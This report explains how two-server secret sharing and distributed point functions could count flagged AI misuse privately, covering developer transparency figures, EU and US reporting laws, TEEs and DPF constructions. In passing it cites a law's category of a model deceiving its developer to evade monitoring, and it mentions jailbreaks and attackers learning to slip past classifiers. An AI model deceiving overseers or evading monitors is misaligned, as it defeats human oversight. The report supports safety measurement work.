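# Counting AI misuse with two servers and distributed point functions: what the method can and cannot guarantee

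## What would be counted, and why not simply publish the totals?

Private aggregation is a branch of cryptography for adding up data from many people or organisations without anyone seeing any single contribution. Its ordinary use is software measurement. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a draft technical specification, gives the example of a health app whose operator may want to know which parts of the app people use most, but doesn't need to know who is reading about a particular disease.

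The same approach could count misuse of AI systems. A company that runs a chatbot, or a regulator that oversees the company, may want to know how many times a month people ask for help with fraud, malware or a weapon, without anyone reading the conversations. One design uses two servers run by separate organisations. Software splits each suspicious event into two numbers that look random and sends one to each server. Each server adds up what it receives, and combining the two sums gives the total. When the list of possible categories is very long, a distributed point function keeps the messages short. No known deployment or paper applies this design to AI misuse. The evidence therefore comes from cryptography, software telemetry and other systems for studying AI use, and applying it to AI misuse is an inference.

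### From a conversation to a flagged event

Before misuse can be counted, someone or something has to decide that a conversation is suspicious. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI models do much of this work. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes "classifiers", versions of Claude that the company has prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular types of policy violation. Several can monitor one conversation at once without interrupting it. Anthropic also computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of images that users upload to its own products and compares them with databases of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes a similar mix of automated tools and human review in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

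A flagged event is one interaction that a classifier or reviewer has marked as suspected misuse and assigned to a category. A histogram is a table of the number of flagged events in each category. It counts suspected rather than actual misuse, since classifiers miss some misuse and flag some innocent requests.

The choice of unit affects the totals more than one might expect. When OpenAI removes a piece of content and also closes the account behind it, its EU figures show two actions. Users who report content choose a category, and the table of user notices keeps that choice even though OpenAI's reviewers sometimes decide that another category fits better. Under the definition above, a person who rewords the same forbidden request forty times produces forty flagged events, though a safety team would probably call that one incident.

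Such a histogram would help the developer's safety team decide where to focus, since a sudden rise in one category may mean that a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) is spreading. A regulator could follow one developer over a year, or compare several, and ask questions when the count in a category changes. Researchers and the public would get a sense of the scale of misuse, which they now learn about largely from what each company chooses to release.

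### What developers publish now

Anthropic's headline figure is the number of accounts it bans, which it reported on its Transparency Hub as 11.4 million for January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). An outsider cannot tell whether misuse rose nearly eightfold, detection improved, or the company closed many accounts for some other reason. The figure isn't broken down by type of misuse, and Anthropic can also ban people for breaching its commercial terms or its rules on which regions it serves. In the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which suggests that a fair number of bans were mistakes but is little guide to the bans that nobody appealed.

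Child-safety reports come closer to a count by category. AI companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that passes them on to law enforcement. Anthropic filed 15,079 in the first half of 2026. Hash matches accounted for 12,614 of these, a classifier that looks for previously unknown material for 2,018, and grooming, trafficking and similar concerns for 193. (The three figures add up to 14,825, and Anthropic does not explain the other 254.)

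For the same months, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC and 126,226 pieces of content. OpenAI's count is eight times Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that its problem is eight times as large. In its child-safety report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI explained that it may file several reports about one user or one piece of content, and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports. The two companies also have different products and numbers of users.

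Threat reports describe a few cases in detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) introduces a set of case studies, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) continues the series. One case in the June report concerns accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The people behind the accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and used it to extract usernames from text and polish work reports, which revealed some of the operation's own security thinking. A histogram would omit these details, but the case study doesn't show how common such operations are. OpenAI also observed in February that these groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so even a perfect count at one developer would probably catch only part of a campaign.

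### Incident reports or counts?

Most AI-specific law calls for incident reports. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means.

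Commitment 9 of that code covers serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a developer that has signed the code must report the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates follow every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. Each incident is therefore documented in detail, but a request for a phishing email that the model refused would be unlikely to qualify as a serious incident.

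Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) pointed out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that the AI Act also mandates some reporting of metrics, in Article 72. That article covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain hiring tools, and does not set up a misuse count for general-purpose chatbots.

The bar in the California Legislature's *SB 53* is much higher. The law applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

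- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" here means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. From January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. These reports will give California some totals, but they will leave out nearly everything that a misuse classifier flags.

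New York's RAISE Act follows the same plan. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. The state's own aggregated reports start in 2028. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley contrasts the 72 hours with California's 15 days and notes that separate state rules like these are in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law.

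The law that does require counts is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an older regulation on online services, from 2022, that was not written with chatbots in mind. It obliges providers to publish periodic figures on their content moderation. Article 15 calls for these to be broken down by type of illegal content or breach of the provider's terms, by detection method and by the restriction applied, all in a standard machine-readable template. OpenAI filed such figures in respect of 2025 for ChatGPT, ChatGPT's search feature, its catalogue of custom GPTs, its developer forum and the video generator Sora 1.

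This is fairly close to a histogram of flagged events, but it covers only users in the EU and counts only the actions the company took, not everything its classifiers flagged. OpenAI's list of covered services does not include the API that other businesses use to build on its models. Anthropic's report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA, and the company says the template's format does not always suit such a service.

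On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT in the DSA's stricter tier, for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that the new duties include assessing and reducing risks from illegal content. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance.

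### The case for misuse statistics, and two warnings

Stein and colleagues want governments to ask for more than incident reports. They argue that tests before release cannot fully predict what happens once people use a model in real settings and connect it to other tools, so governments need data from actual use and need to link it to incidents and specific remedies. They compare this to how the US Food and Drug Administration monitors medicines. The agency follows a drug's effects across the population and connects them with what individual doctors observe. It can then add a warning label or, in the extreme case, take the drug off the market.

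Stein and colleagues list "misuse statistics", such as declined requests and account closures, among the data points that governments could start to request. These figures would help measure the scale of misuse and how well safeguards work. They cite the DSA as the precedent.

They attach two warnings to this item, one of which is that reporting may reward a developer for detecting less. Suppose two developers each face a million attempts at misuse in a month. The first has a classifier that catches nine in ten, so it reports 900,000. The second catches one in ten and reports 100,000, so it appears to have much less misuse. A nervous company might prefer not to have to publish an increase like Anthropic's, from 1.45 million bans to 11.4 million.

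The other warning is that attackers may learn from the published numbers. If a group sends 500 requests of one kind in March, and the published total for that category is 12, the group learns that nearly all of its requests got past the classifier. Attackers can learn the most from small categories. Stein and colleagues say that coordinated ways of sharing such information are needed because of this risk. In practice, a regulator might see the histogram while the public sees a coarser or later version.

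Cryptography addresses neither warning. Even when the two servers add correctly, they count a careless developer's events the same way as anyone else's, and an attacker learns the same thing from a total of 12 however the servers computed it.

### When publishing the totals is enough

Often the best approach is for each developer to count its own flagged events and publish the totals. A developer that runs the classifiers on its own machines already holds the flagged events and can usually read the prompts behind them, so a short script would produce the table. Stein and colleagues see the analysis of users' chat logs as the most privacy-sensitive thing they discuss, and describe most of their other metrics as high-level statistics with little or no personal information. If a developer runs its own classifiers, splitting its events between two servers would mainly hide them from outsiders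 who would never have seen them anyway.

The two-server method is more useful when many organizations hold records of the events and don't want to give them to whoever does the counting. This is common in the AI industry, where one company may develop a model, another host it and a third build the application. Stein and colleagues mention Mistral's largest model, which Microsoft hosts, and the language-learning app Duolingo Max, which connects its users to OpenAI's GPT-4. Business customers also expect confidentiality from their vendors. A bank that runs its own misuse classifier over its employees' conversations might be glad to contribute to an industry-wide total but refuse to tell the model's developer what its staff had tried to do. Rival developers might also be unwilling to share their records with one another, since figures on who uses a model and for what can be commercially sensitive.

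Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. Stein and colleagues expect usage data to be difficult to collect at scale if people host these models on their own hardware. Using two servers does not help much, because it protects people who choose to report, and someone who runs a model at home to misuse it has no reason to report.

### Splitting a number in two

The method is based on additive secret sharing, which is simple enough to do by hand. This example uses single digits and keeps only the last digit of any sum above 9. A client, the party that turns a flagged event into two shares, reports the value 1, meaning "one event in this category". It draws a random digit, say 7, and sends it to server A. It then sends server B the digit that brings the total to 1, which is 4 because 7 + 4 = 11 and the last digit of 11 is 1.

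Server A has learned nothing about the value, because its digit is random. Server B's digit depends on the value, but B has learned nothing about it either. If the value had been 0, the client would have sent B the same 4 whenever it drew a 6, and a 6 is exactly as likely as a 7.

Now let three clients report, two with an event and one without:

| Client | True value | Share for server A | Share for server B |
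|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Last digit of the sum | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Server A reports 4 and server B reports 8. Their sum is 12, and its last digit, 2, is the number of events. Neither server's data reveals which clients had them.

In general, a client with value x draws a random number a between 0 and p − 1 and sets b = x − a modulo p, the remainder when x − a is divided by p. Adding up the a's and b's from all clients gives the sum of the x's, again modulo p. The modulus p has to be larger than any possible total. With p = 10, as in the table, twelve events would be counted as 2.

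A histogram needs one such sum for each category. With 16 categories, the client writes a 1 for the right category and a 0 for each of the other fifteen, then splits each number into two shares, one for each server. Each server receives sixteen random-looking numbers and cannot tell where the 1 is. Sixteen numbers are easy to send, but a list of every string that a report could name would be far too long. Distributed point functions address this problem.

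### The parties and the draft standards

*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parties communicate. The protocol, DAP, has four roles: client, leader, helper and collector. The client might be a user's device, a developer, a business customer or a secure enclave, which is a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot look into. The leader and helper are the only two servers, which the draft calls aggregators. The leader coordinates the work, and the helper has a lighter load. The collector receives the two servers' totals and adds them. One organisation may hold more than one role, and the collector can be one of the two servers.

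The client encrypts one share of its report for the leader and the other for the helper, and sends both to the leader. The leader passes on the helper's share, which it cannot read or alter. The two servers then jointly check that the report is well formed. For a histogram, the check proves that one of the numbers is 1 and all the others are 0, without revealing which one is 1. Geoghegan and colleagues distinguish validity from correctness, because a client can still report something untrue in the proper format.

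Each server then adds its shares of the valid reports to its running totals. The reports behind one published result are called a batch. The servers publish a batch's result only after the batch reaches a minimum size, and they never publish an updated version. If they did so after adding a late report, anyone could subtract the old total from the new one and learn what the late report contained.

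All of this depends on non-collusion, the assumption that at least one server follows the protocol and never pools its shares with the other. If the two servers combine their shares, they can recover every report.

Geoghegan and colleagues also say that reasonable privacy requires a large number of clients. Telemetry from phones or browsers easily meets that condition, but a scheme with only five AI developers as clients would not. The leader can also see how many reports each client uploads, so a developer that sends one report per flagged event reveals its monthly total to the leader, even though the categories stay hidden. To hide the total too, the developer would have to add up its own events first and share only the sums, or pad its uploads with empty reports.

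DAP delivers the shares, and a companion draft by Barnes and colleagues on verifiable distributed aggregation functions (VDAFs) defines the arithmetic. It contains two schemes. Prio3 computes sums, histograms and similar statistics over a list of categories that everyone knows beforehand. Poplar1 uses secret sharing of a point function to find heavy hitters, the strings that clients report more often than a set threshold, without anyone listing them in advance.

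Barnes and colleagues also distinguish two risks. The first is that the parties doing the counting could see an individual contribution, which secret sharing addresses. The second is that the total itself could reveal information, which secret sharing does not prevent. If a batch contains only one report, for example, the total reveals the whole report. For the second risk they recommend differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise, and they say that a complete system typically needs both techniques.

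Neither document is finished. DAP reached draft 20 on 21 October 2026 in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes most of the internet's technical standards. The group has agreed on the text and is waiting for the write-up that precedes formal review, a step it had once planned for December 2023. The VDAF draft, number 22, dates from 14 August 2026 and has the consensus of the Crypto Forum Research Group, part of the task force's research arm. As recently as draft 18, changes broke compatibility with the previous draft. A developer that adopts both now should expect to update its software at least once more.

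### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a developer's model handles one billion conversations a month. Its classifiers flag about one million of them and sort these into 16 categories. Fifteen of the categories average about 67,000 conversations each. The sixteenth, say suspected help with a biological weapon, holds 12.

If only flagged events produce reports, the two servers receive about a million reports a month, each containing sixteen shared numbers, and the collector gets sixteen totals. A regulator would most want to see the total of 12, but it is also the most fragile of the sixteen. Three false alarms would make up a quarter of it, while they would barely change a total of 67,000. Someone who already knew of eleven of the events would also learn from it that there had been one more.

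## From whom would the prompts be hidden?

In that example, the developer held all one million flagged conversations before it split anything into shares. Its classifiers had processed them and its reviewers could read them. Secret sharing would hide each event's category from the two servers, but it can't hide data from a party that has already seen it, as the developer had.

How much privacy the method gives therefore depends on who acts as the client. One of the four main candidates is the secure enclave described earlier, technically called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It can also prove which program it runs.

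| Client that makes the shares | Who can read the prompt | Who knows the category of a single event |
|---|---|---|
| One developer that hosts its own chatbot | The user and the developer | The developer |
| The user's device, with the model and classifier both on it | The user | The user's device |
| A TEE that runs the model and the classifier | The user | Nobody outside the TEE |
| Many developers or business customers, reporting into one total | The user, the reporting firm and any company that hosts the model for it | The reporting firm |

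### Only a code leaves the client

The two servers never receive a prompt in any of these arrangements. The client splits a category or a fixed code into shares and sends one to each server. With 16 categories, each event carries four bits of information, which is too little to reconstruct a conversation.

A finer code can reveal much more. Suppose a classifier answers ten questions about each flagged prompt, such as its language, the type of weapon, the stage of the work and the user's apparent profession, and each question has four possible answers. That makes 4^10 codes, or about 1.05 million, so a million flagged events would average slightly less than one per code. Real prompts would cluster, but many codes would probably still have a count of 1, and a code for "Danish, veterinarian, growing bacteria at home" is practically a summary of someone's prompt. Publishing it would expose that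 person even if the cryptography worked perfectly.

Using a hash of the prompt as the code has a different weakness. The hash looks meaningless, but anyone who suspects that someone typed a particular sentence can hash that sentence and look for the result in the published table. Much of the privacy therefore depends on the choices of whoever writes the list of codes.

### One developer, two outside servers

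The developer of an ordinary hosted chatbot sees the prompt because its computers have to process it. Powerful models mostly run on servers, and Sun and Guzzo (2026) note in *Private AI* that this typically means the provider must be able to see what users type. Companies have long encrypted data on disks and networks, but Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that this protection ends when the model processes the prompt, which then sits in memory as plain text.

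Developers also keep much of this text. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API to monitor abuse and keeps the logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the same period for the company's most capable models from 9 June 2026, including for many business customers whose data Anthropic did not previously keep. No Anthropic employee can read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so when, for example, an automated system flags one, and a tamper-proof log records each access. A misuse histogram would count exactly these flagged conversations, which are the ones a person at the developer is most likely to read.

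Sometimes a company other than the model's developer holds the text. Amazon runs other firms' models on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models and all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days.

In the worked example, the regulator would get the same sixteen totals from two outside servers as from a plain table. Unlike the plain table, the two-server setup has a leader that can see how many reports arrive and when.

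Reporting each event as it happens would prevent a developer from quietly lowering its March figure in April, after seeing how it compares with a rival's, but so would sending the regulator a table every evening. The servers also don't make the developer honest, since it could leave events out of its reports just as it could leave them out of a table.

Statistical offices already work with plain tables. Stein and colleagues mention that payment companies send aggregated data to the UK's Office for National Statistics, and that the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the office require businesses to provide specific data. They suggest the payment data as a model for monitoring AI use.

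A regulator that doesn't trust the developer's counts could ask to run its own counting script on the developer's logs. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at the video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers wrote code using mock data, Dailymotion reviewed it and ran it on the real data, and the researchers received the results without seeing the real data. Dailymotion could have refused. A developer's ability to refuse is a serious limitation for a regulator, but two aggregation servers would not remove it. The cryptography adds little for a single developer that can read its own traffic.

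### The user's device

Running a classifier on the user's phone or laptop hides prompts from the developer only if the model runs there too. If the device sends the prompt to a hosted chatbot, the developer sees it anyway.

OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a model that marks personal data such as names, addresses and passwords in a text. It has 1.5 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active at a time. It doesn't detect misuse, but a misuse classifier of similar size could fit on an ordinary laptop.

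In this arrangement, a plain table does not protect privacy, because one person's table of totals is a record of what that person did. The two servers would let the collector learn that 3,000 devices had flagged a request for malware without anyone learning which devices.

If a device sends a report only when its classifier flags something, the leader can still tell from the upload alone who has had a flagged event. To prevent this, every device would have to report on a fixed schedule and use a seventeenth category, "nothing flagged", when it had no event to report. Ten million devices reporting daily would send 300 million reports a month, nearly all of them in that category.

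The count would also be poor, since anyone misusing a model at home could switch the classifier off.

### A model inside a trusted execution environment

A TEE makes it possible to run a large model on a company's servers while keeping the prompt from the company. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), Biderman, Narayan and Ré describe a version that works as follows:

1. The user's software and the TEE agree on a secret key.
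2. The TEE proves that it is a genuine Nvidia H100 chip running in its confidential mode. This proof is called attestation.
3. The user's software encrypts each message and signs it, with a one-time number that prevents replays.
4. The TEE decrypts the message, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

The extra delay is negligible for models about the size of Qwen-32B (32 billion parameters). Attestation can also cover the software. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the hardware signs a certificate identifying the running code, which an auditor can compare with the published fingerprints of the source code.

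To count misuse, the program inside the TEE would also run a classifier, turn the category into two shares, encrypt one for each server and send them out. The operator would see only encrypted traffic. No known service does this, but Google runs a similar system. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the company studies what people record with the Recorder app on its Pixel phones. If a user has agreed to share data, the phone encrypts some of their transcripts and uploads them. A key service, itself in a TEE, releases the decryption key only to processing steps that the phone has approved. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, then sorts the transcripts into topics inside another TEE. Google receives only the totals for each topic, with random noise added (epsilon is 1 per user in the published example).

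Replacing "business meeting" and "reminder" with "fraud" and "malware" would give something close to a misuse histogram. A real product already uses a language model to sort private text that its operator can't see, which is the hard part. However, Google's TEEs also add up the counts, so the system doesn't show whether a two-server design would work. Lagzdin and Ramage also acknowledge known weaknesses in current TEEs.

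Misuse spread over several conversations is harder to catch. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A classifier that keeps no record of earlier prompts would flag neither conversation. The TEE would need access to an encrypted history of past conversations, or the histogram would leave out some of the more sophisticated misuse.

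Someone also has to decide which program the TEE may run. In Anthropic's published design for confidential inference, this is the job of a "keyserver", which hands out the decryption keys. A developer that controls the keyserver could presumably approve a different program that reads the prompts. Anthropic is exploring versions in which other parties check the code and run independent keyservers. It has also raised the possibility of requiring a safety classifier's signature before the model can run. This requirement would be valuable for a misuse count because it could stop prompts from bypassing the classifier.

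A regulator and a developer could agree on the program. Beers and Toner report a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, both approved the code that a secure enclave would run, and the enclave produced certificates that it had run nothing else. The trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions, so it tested the procedure but not whether it would work at scale.

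It would be simpler for each TEE to keep its own tally and release a table at the end of the month. This would be fine for one machine, but a large service needs thousands, and a table from a machine that handled a few hundred conversations might expose individual events. The two servers can combine the tallies before anyone sees them, or another TEE can, as at Google.

Another option is for the TEE to tell the developer only the category of each event. OpenAI has chosen something like this for business customers. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduces Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity and uses them to decide whether to act.

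A safety team will often prefer this to a histogram, because a total of 12 doesn't identify the account that needs closing. But the developer then learns which customer set off which kind of alarm. Two servers would be better suited to a regulator or researcher who needs the total and has no reason to know which bank or hospital was behind it.

### What confidential services offer in late 2026

How often a TEE could act as the client depends on what companies sell. "Zero data retention" is a promise about storage. OpenAI offers eligible API customers a contract under which it does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The model still processes the prompt as usual, and automated checks still examine it, so there are flagged events to count. OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review, so a person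 at the company may look at them however the events are counted.

Customers cannot easily check such a promise. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, points out that they get a policy statement but no evidence that the software follows it. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 endpoints from its list of those eligible for zero-retention requests.

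Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, announces a system that lets business customers store their activity data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this data for serious misuse and send any flags directly to the customer, without requiring an Anthropic employee to review them. The company planned to make the system broadly available in the autumn.

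Confidential inference goes further because it is meant to prevent the provider from seeing the prompt even while the model is running, but it is still uncommon. InfoQ (2025) reported that Google's Private AI Compute uses AMD's TEE hardware and keeps inputs only as long as a query needs them. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, announced in September 2026 that it was adding confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for business customers, and that it planned to publish the serving software so that auditors could check it. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, OpenAI has given no date for general release.

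Smaller firms have offered TEE-based services for longer, with mixed results. Miller describes a campaign in which researchers planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone trying to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. Phala handles at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens (word fragments) that pass through OpenRouter each day.

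Ordinary users of the big chatbots get little of this protection. OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic keeps conversations on its consumer plans. If a regulator counted misuse across the public in December 2026, most flagged events at these two companies would probably come from services where the developer can read the prompt. TEEs could serve as clients for some business traffic, and for more of it if OpenAI's test goes well.

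### Many firms, one total

Two servers can also help when every firm can read its own prompts, if the firms want to hide their counts from one another. Anthropic's new safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks, could create this situation. Once flags go to the customers, information about misuse is spread over many firms, which may be as reluctant to share it as the bank described earlier.

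Here each firm can add up its own counts for the month and split the sixteen totals into shares, so each server receives just sixteen numbers per firm. The usual histogram check would reject such a report, because the check allows only a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Barnes and colleagues specify another version of Prio3 for lists of numbers, which checks that each number lies within an agreed range. A distributed point function is needed only if the list of categories is very long.

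Suppose three firms have 120, 45 and 300 flagged requests for malware. The collector learns only that the total is 465, whereas plain tables would have shown it each firm's count. But the first firm can subtract its own 120 and learn that the other two had 345, and if the first two firms share their counts, they can work out that the third had 300. With only two firms, each could work out the other's count. The arrangement therefore needs many participants, and preferably no single firm that accounts for most of the total.

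The simplest alternative is a trusted office that collects every firm's table and publishes only the sum. Firms willing to show their figures to a statistics agency or an industry body don't need secret sharing. The case for two servers is stronger when the firms trust no such body, for instance because they are in different countries or fear that a court could order it to hand over its files. National statistics agencies have a similar problem sharing data with one another, and Beers and Toner note that the non-profit OpenMined is helping those of the United States, Canada and Italy to analyse their data jointly without exposing it. This is the nearest precedent for pooling misuse counts, although it concerns official statistics and Beers and Toner don't say that it uses two aggregation servers.

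With pooled counts, the regulator could no longer see whether one developer's count had tripled or compare two developers. Stein and colleagues warn, from experience in other industries, that full confidentiality for companies can bring commercial interests into conflict with public safety. A regulator that can demand each firm's table may reasonably prefer to do so, and use the pooled count only for firms it cannot compel.

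The firms would also have to agree on which of them reports a given prompt. A single prompt may pass through a bank, the maker of an application, a cloud host and the model's developer, and each may run its own classifier. If all four report it, the total rises by four, and the servers cannot detect the duplicates because they receive only random-looking shares.

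## How does a distributed point function let two servers count?

Sharing one number per category works well for 16 categories. The finer classifier described earlier has 4^10 = 2^20 possible codes, about a million, so reporting each flagged event would mean sharing about a million numbers, all but one of them zero. At eight bytes each, the numbers would take up 8 MiB, though the report carries only 20 bits of information.

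Because the vector is almost all zeros, a distributed point function (DPF) can represent the two shares as a pair of short keys, one for each server. Each server can expand its key into its share of the full vector. For a million codes, a key takes about 349 bytes.

*Distributed Point Functions and Their Applications* (Gilboa and Ishai, 2014) introduced the idea, mainly as a way to read from a database privately. Two servers hold the same database, and a user sends each of them a key. The user combines their answers to get the entry they wanted, but neither server learns which entry that was. A system for counting misuse would use the same kind of keys to write to a table instead. Each report would add 1 to one entry, and neither server could read the table on its own.

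### What the two keys have to do

A point function is zero everywhere except at one input. For an input α and a value β, it is:

f(x) = β if x = α, and f(x) = 0 for every other x.

In a report of a flagged event, α would be the event's category, written as a string of n bits, and β would be 1. The domain size is N = 2^n, the number of possible strings.

A DPF consists of two algorithms:

- Gen takes α and β and produces two keys, k0 and k1. The client runs it, then sends k0 to server A and k1 to server B.
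- Eval takes one key and any string x and produces a number. Each server runs it with its own key.

Correctness means that Eval(k0, x) + Eval(k1, x) = f(x) for every x. As in ordinary secret sharing, the addition is modulo a fixed number, such as 2^64.

Security means that one key alone reveals nothing about α or β beyond the length of the strings and the range of the output. Cryptographers define this precisely using a simulator, a program that produces fake keys from the length and the range, without α or β. The DPF is secure if no feasible computation can distinguish the fake keys from real ones. A server that could extract the category from a real key could distinguish them, because the same method would fail on a fake key.

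The word "feasible" makes this guarantee weaker than that of ordinary secret sharing, in which random shares of a number hide it even from someone with unlimited computing power. Gilboa and Ishai explain that a two-server DPF with perfect secrecy would need keys whose length grows exponentially with n. Short keys rely instead on a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random, and that always gives the same string for the same seed.

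This is a mild assumption by the standards of cryptography. Gilboa and Ishai prove that DPFs exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *Information-Theoretic Distributed Point Functions* (Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues, 2022) avoids the assumption and keeps the keys fairly short, but its scheme needs three servers, and a majority of them must be honest. With two servers, someone who stored a key today and broke the generator decades later could recover the category. That risk is probably acceptable for a coarse category such as "fraud", but less clearly so for a code that describes a prompt in detail.

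### From a table to a tree

Gilboa and Ishai's construction starts by arranging the million codes in a grid of, say, 1,024 rows of 1,024. Each key contains one seed per row instead of a full row of numbers, and the server uses the generator to expand each seed into its row. Both keys contain the same seeds, except in the row that contains α. In every other row, the two expansions are equal and cancel when combined. In α's row, the combination is random noise.

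The client repairs that row with two correction strings, which it includes in both keys. Each key also has one bit per row that determines which string the server adds. In the 1,023 ordinary rows, the servers' bits agree, so both add the same string and it cancels too. In α's row, the bits differ, so the servers add different strings. The client chooses the strings so that together they remove the noise, leaving β at α and zeros in the rest of the row.

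This shrinks a key from about N numbers to about the square root of N. The two lists of seeds and bits also differ in only one place, so the client can repeat the step on them. With 128-bit seeds and a one-bit output, a key for 2^20 strings takes 1,298 bytes, compared with 131,072 for the full table.

*Function Secret Sharing* (Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai, 2015) replaced the grid with a binary tree, which handles the string one bit at a time. The key length now grew in proportion to n instead of n^1.58. This cut the key for 160-bit strings from about 62,000 bytes to about 10,000, but it hardly helped for 20-bit strings, whose key still took about 1,290 bytes. A 2016 follow-up with the same main title helped short strings more. Its full version (Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai, 2020) describes a tree whose keys are about a quarter as long, or 341 bytes for 20-bit strings.

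### How one step of the tree works

In the 2016 version, each server can build a binary tree with one leaf for every possible string. The path from the root to a leaf spells out the string, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Every node has a seed, typically 128 bits long, and one extra bit called the control bit. The generator turns a node's seed into a new seed and control bit for each of its two children. A server therefore needs only the root's seed and control bit to start the tree.

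The client has to maintain two conditions all the way down:

- At every node on the path to α, the two servers have unrelated seeds and different control bits.
- At every node off the path, they have the same seed and the same control bit.

The root is on the path, so the client draws two different random root seeds, one for each server, and the control bit starts at 0 for server A and 1 for server B. Off the path, the servers have equal seeds, which produce equal children, so nothing more needs to happen. At each node on the path, the servers have different seeds, which produce different values for both children. The values should differ for the child that continues the path, but the servers should hold the same values for its sibling, which is off the path.

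The client solves this with a correction word, a short string that it puts in both keys for each level of the tree. A server whose control bit is 1 applies the correction word to both children by XOR, which flips each bit where the correction word has a 1. A server whose control bit is 0 leaves both children unchanged. On the path, only one server makes the change, so it can make the two servers' values for the sibling equal. Off the path, either both servers make the change or neither does, so values that were equal stay equal.

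Here is one fork with invented 4-bit seeds, where the path turns right:

| | Left seed | Left control bit | Right seed | Right control bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A (control bit 0) | 1100 | 1 | 0101 | 0 |
| Server B (control bit 1), before correction | 0111 | 0 | 1001 | 0 |
| Correction word | 1011 | 1 | 1011 | 1 |
| Server B, after correction | 1100 | 1 | 0010 | 1 |

The client knows both root seeds, so it can run the generator for both servers. The two left seeds, 1100 and 0111, differ in the first, third and fourth bits, which gives the correction 1011. Flipping those bits in server B's left seed turns it into server A's. The client also sets the two correction bits so that the left control bits agree and the right ones differ.

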